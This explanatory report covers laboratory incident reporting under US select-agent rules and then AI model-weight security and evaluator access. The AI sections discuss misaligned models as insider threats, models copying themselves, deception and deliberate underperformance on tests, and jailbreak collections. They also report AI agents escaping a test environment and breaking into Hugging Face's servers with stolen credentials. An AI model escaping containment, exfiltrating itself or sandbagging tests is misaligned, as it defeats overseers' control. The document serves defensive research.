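A laboratory must report any release of a select agent, but the government usually learns of a release only if the laboratory notices and reports it. In the best-known failures to report, security secrecy played little part. It did more harm afterwards, by limiting what other laboratories could learn from the incidents.

### Tularemia at Boston University

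In April 2004 a laboratory at Boston University received a vial of bacteria from the University of Nebraska. The researchers believed it held only a weakened strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, but it also contained a fully virulent strain. Inhaled tularemia can kill 30 to 60% of untreated patients. The weakened strain was not known to have made anyone ill. It was not a select agent, so the researchers used the bacteria in vaccine work at biosafety level 2, below high containment.

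*Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers* (Barry, 2005) gives the findings of the city's health commission. Two researchers fell ill in May and a third in September. They went to three different clinics, where no doctor diagnosed tularemia, and the university's occupational health centre was not involved at first. All three recovered after taking antibiotics.

An internal inquiry found that Peter Rice, the university's chief of infectious disease research, had reason to suspect an exposure as early as September. He waited at least a month too long to halt the project, according to the Boston Globe's *Probe cites lag before BU lab work was halted* (2005). The laboratory received worrying test results on 28 October. The university told the state on 9 November and the city a day later, although state law required notice within 24 hours, The Spokesman-Review reported.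 The public first heard on 18 January 2005, about two months after health officials did, according to Kittredge in *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny*.

The public was not told because tularemia, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* explains, does not pass from person to person. That reason had nothing to do with security. The university also had a reason to avoid bad news, because it was seeking approval for a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level, and public hearings were under way, according to CIDRAP News' *Rabbit blood suspected in Boston tularemia cases*. Barry attributed part of the delay to the researchers' belief that their strain was harmless. That reasonably explains the delay over the summer, but not the 12 days after the October results.

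The security rules worked as Congress intended but did not prevent the infections. The university kept the virulent strains it knew about in a locked freezer under video surveillance, and each delivery needed two signatures, but nobody checked what was in the vials on the open bench. On one genetic test, CDC could not distinguish the strain that infected the researchers from one of the strains in the freezer. The frozen strain was not the source, because it had arrived in late August and nobody had opened its container. Barry later suggested that the Nebraska laboratory might have used blood from an infected rabbit.

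Barry concluded that better monitoring of staff health might have prevented the third infection. *Disease surveillance in Boston biological research laboratories* (Barry, Gunn and Pendarvis, 2006) explains that Boston then wrote its own rules on medical monitoring in laboratories. Boston University eventually opened its new high-containment laboratory and began posting incident summaries online. Its *NEIDL Agent Incident Reporting Summary* (2021), which covers July to September 2020, lists no incidents.

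### Brucella and Q fever at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006 a microbiologist at Texas A&M University helped colleagues with an experiment on *Brucella*, a select agent that infects livestock and causes a flu-like illness in people. She normally worked on tuberculosis but knew how to operate the chamber that turned the bacteria into a fine mist. She became infected while cleaning it. CDC inspectors visited the campus 13 days later and found nothing wrong, because nobody yet knew of the infection, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

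She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had flu. Employers did not generally tell doctors which pathogens their staff handled. A specialist later found an unknown microbe in her blood, and she remembered the *Brucella* experiment. The state laboratory confirmed the diagnosis on 16 April, by which time she was seriously ill. She told the university, which did not tell CDC for another year.

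Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project, which had asked hundreds of institutions for their biosafety minutes, discovered the case through Texas's open-records law. The group was examining laboratories that hoped to host a new national biodefence centre, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The university reported the infection in April 2007, and on 20 April the CDC ordered it to stop working with *Brucella*.

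CDC's inspectors then found medical records showing that several workers at Texas A&M University had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had known about these results since April 2006 but did not report them until 24 April 2007. The Sunshine Project made them public in late June in *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)*, complaining that the university had withheld the records despite requests since October 2006. On 30 June CDC suspended all of the university's work on select agents. It refused to say which agents the order covered, citing security.

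The university said it had thought it needed to report only confirmed illnesses. This explanation is plausible for the Q fever results, because none of those workers became ill. The university also told GAO that one of them had previously worked in a Chinese laboratory where the bacterium was present. But the explanation does not account for the *Brucella* case, because the state laboratory had confirmed that illness a year before the university reported it.

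CDC sent 18 investigators in July. They found that the university had done some experiments without approval, could not account for three vials and had let unapproved people access select agents at least seven times, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The infected woman had no authorisation to work with *Brucella*, so reporting her illness promptly would also have revealed a breach of the access rules. Nobody has shown that the university kept quiet for this reason, but it is the clearest example in these cases of a security rule giving a laboratory a reason to hide an accident.

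The case became public because Texas A&M is a state university and the secrecy clause in the 2002 Act binds only federal agencies. A request to CDC would have failed even without the clause, since CDC had no report to release.

In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine in the programme's history. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reported that the university's new president had proposed the amount so that research could restart sooner. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, though the University of California had paid $450,000 over an anthrax shipment, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

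### Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 and 2015

CDC enforces the select agent rules. In June 2014, scientists at its Atlanta headquarters sent anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead to colleagues in less protected laboratories. They discovered the mistake on 13 June, and the agency announced it six days later. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with live bacteria, but none became ill.

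CDC was slower to deal with another mistake. In May 2014, scientists at the Department of Agriculture found that an influenza sample from CDC contained H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, and told the CDC laboratory that had sent it. CDC's director did not hear about it until July, about six weeks later. The agency then told the public within days. Secrecy rules cannot explain the delay, because everyone involved in it was entitled to know.

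On 1 July 2014 a government scientist found decades-old vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington, and officials announced the discovery a week later. Only two laboratories in the world, one of them at the CDC, have international permission to keep the virus. The vials were not listed in any inventory, so for decades nobody could have reported them.

The largest failure emerged in May 2015, when a private laboratory grew bacteria from a supposedly dead anthrax sample sent by Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. The private laboratory told CDC, and the Pentagon made the matter public within a week. Dugway had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world over 12 years, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), but no one fell ill.

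Nobody knew that the bacteria in these shipments were alive, so nobody was concealing an incident. Better records of earlier failures to kill pathogens might have given some warning, but the government's incident forms did not reliably identify such failures. In 2016 GAO recommended changing the forms.

CDC had published detailed accounts of its own anthrax and influenza accidents by mid-August 2014. The 2002 Act entitled outsiders to much less detail from CDC about a similar accident at a university.

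### Reliance on laboratories to report themselves

GAO concluded in 2009 that federal oversight depended partly on laboratories monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents. Experts told GAO that many accidents probably went unreported because they had no serious consequences. CDC had little capacity to find them. In 2004 it had 25 inspectors for 415 registered biosafety level 3 laboratories, or about 17 per inspector. By 2008 it had 28 inspectors for 1,362 laboratories, or about 49 per inspector.

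GAO identified eight barriers to reporting in the scientific literature. They included poor training, having to report through several layers of management, embarrassment, fear of punishment, and the lack of any useful response to past reports, but not security secrecy. GAO recommended that the government define an exposure clearly and create a way for laboratories to learn from each other's accidents.

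Eight years later GAO found that sharing was still limited, this time mainly because of security concerns. The programme did not tell other laboratories which institutions were registered, which agents they held or how they had broken the rules. In 2016 it helped create an online forum where registered laboratories could exchange information, and it held a workshop that December. Some attendees said they had never before had a chance to share lessons with their counterparts elsewhere, although the rules had been in force for more than a decade.

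GAO found no agreement on how much more the programme could safely share. Many laboratory representatives wanted more information about incidents elsewhere, but many also thought that the public already received enough. Officials pointed out that laboratories were free to publish information about their own accidents. The national laboratory in Galveston and two federal laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland already did so. These laboratories hold some of the most dangerous pathogens in the country, so their example suggests that much information about accidents can be public without compromising security.

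Inspectors also spent time on security checks, such as counting vials and confirming that "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. Experts told GAO that counting vials did little to prevent theft. No laboratory had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003, but serious accidents had continued. Agriculture officials replied that Congress had created the programme for security. They added that inspectors can check for a lock on a door more easily than they can check whether people work safely.

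The regulators were also not independent of every laboratory they inspected, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run their own. They had agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories, but the department's inspectors led at least three inspections of its own laboratories in 2015 because officials had overlooked a change to the agreement. The programme suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, only one of them at a federal laboratory.

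No federal laboratory had ever paid a fine. The health department's inspector general argued that a fine would only move money around within the government, and that a plan to correct the problem worked better. This argument is reasonable, but the programme was inconsistent about which cases it sent to the inspector general. It referred several laboratories for failing to kill pathogens properly, but not the health department's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014.

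In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratory safety and doesn't run any of the laboratories it regulates. A counter-terrorism office oversees the security of the most dangerous pathogens. A laboratory's parent agency has an obvious interest in avoiding embarrassment, although independent oversight does not guarantee good reporting.

### A survey of biosafety officers

In January 2020 David Manheim, a researcher at the campaign group 1Day Sooner, tried to find out how much goes unreported. *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* describes his questionnaire of 19 main questions, which he designed with help from the board of ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety staff, and sent to the association's email list.

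Sixty-two people replied to Manheim's survey, and two asked him not to use their answers. An earlier survey had reached 712 members and associates with responsibility for biosafety, so he estimated the response rate at about 8.7%. Of the 60 respondents he included, 41 oversaw at least one biosafety level 3 laboratory. Most of those who gave a location were in the United States.

Nearly all respondents (97%) worked at institutions that required staff to report exposures to at least some pathogens, but 63% said these reports did not usually leave the institution. Among the 41 who oversaw level 3 laboratories, only 34% said they sent reports to a national agency and 29% to a state or local one. These figures may be too low, since some respondents seem not to have counted serious incidents reported by other routes.

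Among the officers, 82% agreed that workers understood why reporting mattered for their own safety, but 82% also agreed that there were significant disincentives to reporting. Manheim asked these 49 respondents what the disincentives were and let them choose more than one.

| Disincentive | Share of the 49 respondents |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 59% |
| Loss of a job | 51% |
| Complexity or difficulty of reporting | 51% |
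| Social pressure | 49% |

The survey cannot show how many accidents go unreported. The biosafety officers who answered were guessing at other people's motives, and may have been unusually conscientious or unusually worried. None reported overseeing a laboratory at biosafety level 4, but the two with the largest level 3 workforces left that question blank, and Manheim suspected this was deliberate. There were so few level 4 laboratories that a respondent from one would have been easy to identify.

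One respondent estimated that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of incidents with select agents and other dangerous pathogens. If this one person's guess is roughly right, the select agent rules get staff to report serious incidents, but most of the near misses that could have warned staff go unrecorded.

According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, an anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012 uncovered many previously unknown events, and its results implied about 1,000 possible accidents a year nationwide. Only a quarter of the respondents worked at biosafety level 3, and nearly half did mainly clinical work, so the figure is weak evidence of how often accidents happen in the most dangerous research.

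### Why laboratories kept quiet

Fear of punishment explains some of the failures to report, though fear of fines probably doesn't, and losing permission to work was a greater threat. When Texas A&M failed to report its *Brucella* case, most fines were small compared with its $18 million grant for biodefence research. By the time the university offered to pay $1 million, it had already lost nearly eight months of select agent research. Individual workers could also lose their jobs.

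Penalties can also encourage reporting if they fall on people who hide accidents. A quarter of Manheim's respondents named legal penalties for failing to report as a reason that workers would report. One officer said that moving from a punitive culture to an understanding one had led to more reports, but that staff still feared for their jobs. A laboratory could reasonably promise not to punish workers who report accidents honestly, while still punishing those who hide them. This promise would be harder to make at Texas A&M, where the accident itself was evidence that somebody had broken the access rules.

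Reputation seems at least as important as the fear of penalties. Both universities had accidents to disclose while they were trying to win a new laboratory, and bad publicity could have cost them far more than any fine they had reason to expect. CDC's influenza staff faced no fine but still took weeks to tell their director. People also kept accidents quiet before the select agent penalties existed. In December 2001 the Army scientist Bruce Ivins tested and cleaned a shared office after a colleague worried that she had come into contact with anthrax. According to GAO, he did not record this or tell his superiors.

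The evidence that legal secrecy kept these laboratories silent is weak. No secrecy law stopped Boston University from telling the city or Texas A&M from telling CDC. The 2002 Act guarantees that CDC will not give a notification to a journalist, which might even encourage laboratories to report. The guarantee did not lead Texas A&M to do so, but a single case can't show how other laboratories responded to it.

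Secrecy more clearly limited who could learn from the reports that did arrive. The programme could have sent other laboratories anonymous accounts of accidents without breaking the 2002 Act, so it was more cautious than Congress required.

### The reports that laboratories do send

Laboratories report many select agent accidents to the government, which is good evidence against widespread concealment. They reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010, or about 91 a year. In 2018 they reported 193 releases, eight losses and no thefts, according to an official report to Congress quoted by Judicial Watch, a conservative campaign group. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. None of those releases caused illness or spread outside the laboratory.

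Reports rose while the number of people permitted to handle select agents fell, from about 14,500 in GAO's 2009 count (slightly lower than Gottron and Shea's) to 8,902 in 2024. The rate therefore rose from roughly six reports a year per 1,000 people to about 31. Laboratories have probably become better at recognising and reporting incidents, or now report less serious ones, since the work is unlikely to have become five times more dangerous. The totals can't prove either explanation, but a rising count may be a sign of better safety.

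The programme also received nine reports of losses in 2024. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors. Again, nobody reported a theft.

Since 2016 the programme has published annual totals, which show the public broad trends without revealing where any pathogen is kept. A safety officer cannot learn from them how a particular accident happened. The totals also omit much dangerous work, because many pathogens that need a high-containment laboratory, such as hantavirus and West Nile virus, were not select agents when GAO investigated in 2009.

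The rules for reporting an accident depend on the pathogen, the experiment and sometimes the source of funding. A laboratory that exposes a worker to plague must tell the select agent programme. If a worker inhales a genetically modified version of an unlisted virus, an institution that follows NIH's guidelines must tell NIH. The institution has 30 days to report most problems but must report an exposure at biosafety level 3 as soon as possible, according to Virginia Tech's policy (2021). If the worker inhales the natural form instead, the laboratory may not have to tell any federal biosafety agency. The worker's doctor may have to report the disease to the state, but that report need not explain how the worker caught it.

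The two federal systems also differ on which incidents must be reported. The select agent programme does not require a report of a spill inside a safety cabinet, or one where the worker wore a powered respirator, because nobody was exposed. NIH requires reports of such spills if the material contains recombinant DNA. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found the select agent rule more reasonable. That rule reduces paperwork, but the programme may not learn of a near miss until the same mistake exposes a worker without a respirator.

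Canada has a simpler system. Every licensed laboratory that works with human pathogens must report incidents to the national public health agency without delay and follow up with a report on causes and corrections (*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*). The agency analyses the reports and publishes the results. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. They could break these down by cause and severity, which is more useful for prevention than a total alone. Canada still depends on laboratories to report honestly, but they do not first have to work out whether a pathogen is on a security list.

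### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The select agent programme released its 2024 report in September 2025, and in July 2026 this was still the newest one listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. Inspection reports have meanwhile become slower. The programme issued 197 final inspection reports in 2024, all within its target of 30 working days, according to its annual summary. In 2025 it issued 164, 88% of them on time. That is still much better than in 2016, when CDC took up to 224 working days to issue a report.

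CDC and the Department of Agriculture have also proposed a separate form for reporting discoveries of unregistered select agents, such as the smallpox vials found in 2014. Laboratories have had to report these discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which has no proper place to explain how a forgotten vial was found. A separate form might help officials see how often such discoveries happen.

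NIH made a larger change in June 2025, when it began requiring institutions that follow its guidelines to post the minutes of their biosafety committees online. In 2007 Hammond's group used such minutes to find nine accidents, four of which exposed workers, at other level 3 laboratories. Anyone can now look for similar cases without filing a request, although a committee can still write minutes too brief to be of much use.

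In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. He also told the White House science office to write a new oversight policy within 120 days, but the office missed the deadline. The policy was to include a public source of information about such research, while protecting national security and trade secrets. This disclosure plan covers research programmes and grants, so it would not by itself require a laboratory to tell the public about an accident.

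## Protecting model weights and its effect on safety staff, 2023 to 2026

A thief can steal an AI model's weights by copying them, so, as with bacteria taken from a vial, nothing goes missing. The copy is also cheap to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, but an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run a model for every thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. The thief also needs suitable computers and some knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal.

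Someone who steals a model's weights can escape the developer's monitoring and remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres. The company can't recall the stolen copy or correct its faults.

Two early leaks showed how easily weights could spread. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners in 2023, but somebody posted it on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral leaked, apparently through an employee of another company Mistral had trusted with it.

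### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then described five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
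| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

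In 2024 RAND thought the fifth level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. At that level, security would come before keeping systems running, so engineers could not, for example, connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. At the fourth level, RAND gave preventing leaks priority over a company's other goals, which, taken literally, could include safety research.

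The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless companies limited access to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If, hypothetically, each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 9.5% with 1,000 people and 0.3% with 30.

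### The controls that companies adopted

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were completing the second level and moving towards the third. Some were well behind, and researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. The estimate was informal because companies do not publish their levels.

The same month, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its most capable model, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. But on 14 May it also amended its safety policy so that the security standard for such models no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued in February 2026, remained a voluntary framework (Anthropic 2026). Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly the third or fourth level of RAND's scale for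 models that could speed up or automate AI research.

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a detailed plan for the fifth level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force is a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads and that includes security engineers from AI companies. The draft is meant to enable companies to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

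Under the draft, a company would keep its most capable models in "weight enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. Only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. Two authorised people would have to approve operations on the weights, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave.

The cap relies on weights being far larger than answers. If the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second, a thief needs about 116 days to get them out, while a few pages of text take a fraction of a second to send. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps, and some thought the caps would severely hamper legitimate work.

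### Closed projects at OpenAI

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes the newspaper's sources as unnamed people close to the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff could work only on projects they were cleared for, and internal systems stayed offline unless approved to connect. The company called this "information tenting". During development of its o1 model in 2024, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices.

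Some staff found these rules almost impossible to work with. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person as telling the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI has since refined its approach. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

These complaints are evidence that closed projects slowed work in general, but they include no example of a safety test that OpenAI delayed or a fault that it missed. Safety researchers may have had access to the o1 project from the start.

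The gain to security is also hard to judge. OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model on answers from OpenAI's own models. Anyone with a customer account could have collected those answers, so limiting which employees can see a project would not have prevented this, though it does protect unreleased methods.

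Safety staff could lose their jobs for breaking information rules. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers said they were fired for their concern about safety.

### Interpretability research

Beyond these reports, the harm to safety research must mostly be inferred from the access that each kind of work needs. Interpretability researchers need the most access because they study how a model works internally, for example to look for signs of deception that do not appear in its answers. They record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and sometimes alter them to see how the output changes. They also use gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would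 affect the output. Volkov and colleagues consider interpretability almost impossible without gradients, and computing a model's gradients requires running its weights.

The SL5 draft therefore places interpretability research inside the weight enclaves, where it also bans interactive programming. Much of this research is exploratory. A researcher writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes the code. Someone who can try 20 versions in a day would need ten working days to try them if each version had to wait half a day for testing and a signature.

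The cap would also make it slow to analyse the data outside the enclave. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations for one token then take up 2 megabytes, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. The activations for a 1,000-token answer come to 2 gigabytes, which would take about five and a half hours to leave the enclave at 100 kilobytes a second.

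According to the draft, companies could save capacity by processing outputs before they leave the enclave, for instance by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers. But safety staff read that reasoning for signs that a model is planning something harmful, so a company that removed it would need to run its monitoring inside the enclave or keep the reasoning there for staff to examine.

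Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the strictest checks on what code may do are feasible for interpretability and other common kinds of work.

### Testing models without safeguards

When a model refuses to discuss nerve gas, safety staff cannot tell how much information about it the model could provide, so they test a version that does not refuse. They need to send this version many questions, and they may have to create it themselves by training the model further, which requires access to the weights.

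A model version without safeguards is especially dangerous to lose because a thief would not have to remove them. RAND's third security level includes "avoiding model interactions that bypass monitoring or constraints". If the constraints include a model's refusals, this rules out testing such a version for dangerous abilities. A company could instead leave the monitoring on and limit the tests to a few named people, but then fewer people would be looking for those abilities.

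The SL5 draft could also stop testers from bringing in their materials. It classes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as malicious code. Companies would have to screen all incoming data for jailbreaks, including prompts and test questions, and a working filter would quarantine a safety team's collection of them. People would review the quarantined data, so the team could probably get its collection through eventually, but the reviewers would have to understand why the team needed several thousand attacks.

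### Reviewing training data

Staff who review training data do not need the weights. Their work serves both safety and security: they look for text that could teach a model dangerous skills, test questions that would inflate its scores, and examples planted by an attacker. They need to read the data and know how the company selected and mixed it, so compartmentalization is the control most likely to obstruct them.

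*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers how a company might protect the techniques it uses to build better models. These are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The report describes five levels of protection with increasingly strict compartments. At the second, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. At the third, each compartment has a codeword and a list of authorised staff. At the fifth, people in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other. According to the report, this is particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

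The report gives the fictional example of Dr Chen, who helps choose training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data mix. In a company that does not compartmentalise information, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Dr Chen is not a safety reviewer, but someone trying to trace a model's bad behaviour back to its training data might well need the same information.

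One measure at the fourth level would have the company circulate slightly altered versions of its training recipes and internal documents, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it. A safety researcher who relied on an altered recipe could reach the wrong conclusion about how a model was trained.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the benefit of the strictest measures was worth the cost. They did not generally dispute that strong security was needed or that it would be costly. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI safety, so the study is weak evidence of how much compartments would hinder safety research.

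### The case for strict limits

Exempting safety staff from these controls would be risky. An interpretability researcher with full access could leak the weights as easily as any other engineer, and a spy who learned of the exemption would know to target safety staff's laptops. A good security department is not enough to stop insiders. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design, although many people in the industry regard Google as a leader in security.

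AI models that can act on their own are also potential insider threats. A model that writes code and runs experiments for a company already has access that an outside hacker would have to steal. ABC News reported that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

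Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against foreign states, although their first draft contains nothing designed specifically for such models. A cap on outgoing data would slow a model trying to copy itself as much as it would slow a human thief, so it protects safety directly, even if it also hinders interpretability researchers. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that containment could not hold a superintelligent system indefinitely but could give people time to find better solutions.

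How useful that time is depends partly on how much safety research people can do in it. Interpretability research and testing a model without its safeguards are two ways a company might discover that the model is untrustworthy. If security rules slow this work too much, the company may keep using a dangerous model longer.

### Arrangements that preserve access

RAND thought that better software could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. A researcher could use an approved tool to request the activations for a particular sentence without being able to download the weights. If the company tested and signed a flexible tool once, the researcher could change its settings without waiting for a new signature each time. Such tools would work better for routine measurements than for inventing new methods.

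The SL5 draft lets companies keep lower-risk models outside the enclaves and allows faster experimentation there. A team could develop a method on one of these weaker models, then submit the finished code for use on the most capable one. This approach fails for any behaviour that appears only in the most capable model.

Volkov and colleagues recommend secure reading rooms of the kind that intelligence agencies use. People surrender their phones at the door and can work freely inside, but they cannot leave with paper or storage devices. The proposal is mainly for outside auditors, though it would work for employees too. For research in general, they suggest locked-down laptops with a screen and keyboard but no way to connect a memory stick or printer. Someone could still photograph the screen, but could not easily copy a terabyte of weights that way.

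Tiered clearance would match the checks on each person to the access they need. The SL5 draft has five tiers, from ordinary office staff to the custodians of the weights. All staff would fill in a detailed disclosure form, and those in the top two tiers would also be interviewed. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times.

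These rules could cause the same delays as in select agent laboratories, where one absence could hold up work if few people had clearance. Under the draft, even a researcher in the second-highest tier would need a custodian as an escort. Foreign staff could face longer waits. Thiergart said in 2025 that AI companies had many foreign engineers, including some whom nobody could replace, and that US government clearances were too slow for the industry. The draft leaves open how companies should screen people who are not US citizens. It does allow provisional access during vetting, with extra safeguards.

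Companies can ease some of the conflict by planning for it. They can clear a few safety researchers for each closed project at the start, before anyone urgently needs their advice. They can also share part of a secret. Dr Chen may need to know only which kinds of data the recipe works best with, and a colleague could tell her that without revealing the recipe.

Emergencies need separate approval rules. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public safety depends on an immediate response. A company could require two people to approve copying a model's weights but let one person shut the model down.

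The effect of the stricter arrangements on auditors' productivity remains uncertain. Volkov and colleagues asked whether working in a secure room would reduce it by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten, and left the question for future research.

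## Giving outside evaluators access without leaks, 2023 to 2026

An AI company can vet its own safety researchers and control the machines they use. It has less control over outside evaluators, the independent people or organizations that test its models or review its safety claims. Partly for that reason, most outside evaluators have been able to do little more than send a model questions and read its answers, as any paying customer can.

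For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out how access to models affected research. None of the 25 papers on interpretability relied on a company's query service alone. In 23 of them, the researchers used models that their own organisation had built or that anybody could download. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined whether they could do a project at all.

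Researchers also made mistakes because they knew too little about the models. One explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and learned only after publishing that it had not.

Nobody can say what the abandoned projects would have found. Some interviewees thought evaluators could still learn a good deal from queries alone, and one was fairly confident that no interpretability method was yet good enough to support safety claims.

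### The limits of queries

A year later, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that querying a model was not enough. A model can receive so many inputs that an evaluator has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads one five-word phrase, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10²⁰ such phrases, and an evaluator who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

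Evaluators who can only query a model also have difficulty telling whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. Companies also had an interest in how much access evaluators got. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated.

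*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit because they show how the system behaves, whatever is going on inside it, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues. If a model gives an evaluator working instructions for a weapon, the evaluator knows there is a problem without seeing the model's weights, but queries are much weaker evidence when the evaluator finds nothing.

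### What deeper access reveals and what could leak

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three grades. Black-box access lets evaluators query the model. Grey-box access also gives them some information from inside the model and lets them fine-tune it (train it further). White-box access gives them full access to the model's internal workings.

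Even within black-box access, a company can let evaluators do things customers can't, such as switch off the filters, read the model's written reasoning, or query a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse. This access helps evaluators see how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed. But a dishonest evaluator, or a thief who stole an evaluator's login, could use the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. A rival could also copy some of the model's abilities by training on its ordinary answers, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing.

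At the next grade of access, an evaluator may see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read that rate from a single query, while one who sees only the answers needs about 2,500 queries to estimate it with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

But these numbers also reveal something about the model's design. A model may calculate scores for 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out how long that list is.

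Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Evaluators can also use it to find out how easily somebody could undo the model's safety training. If their training examples leaked, they could help an attacker do the same to another model.

Evaluators with white-box access can look for internal signs that a model is lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. But an evaluator who can copy the weights can leak the entire model. Activations and gradients, the internal measurements that interpretability researchers use, may also help a thief reconstruct parts of it.

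Casper and colleagues proposed a compromise they called "de facto white-box" access, in which the company runs the evaluator's methods on its own servers and keeps the weights there. They thought evaluators could still do everything full white-box access permits except copy the model.

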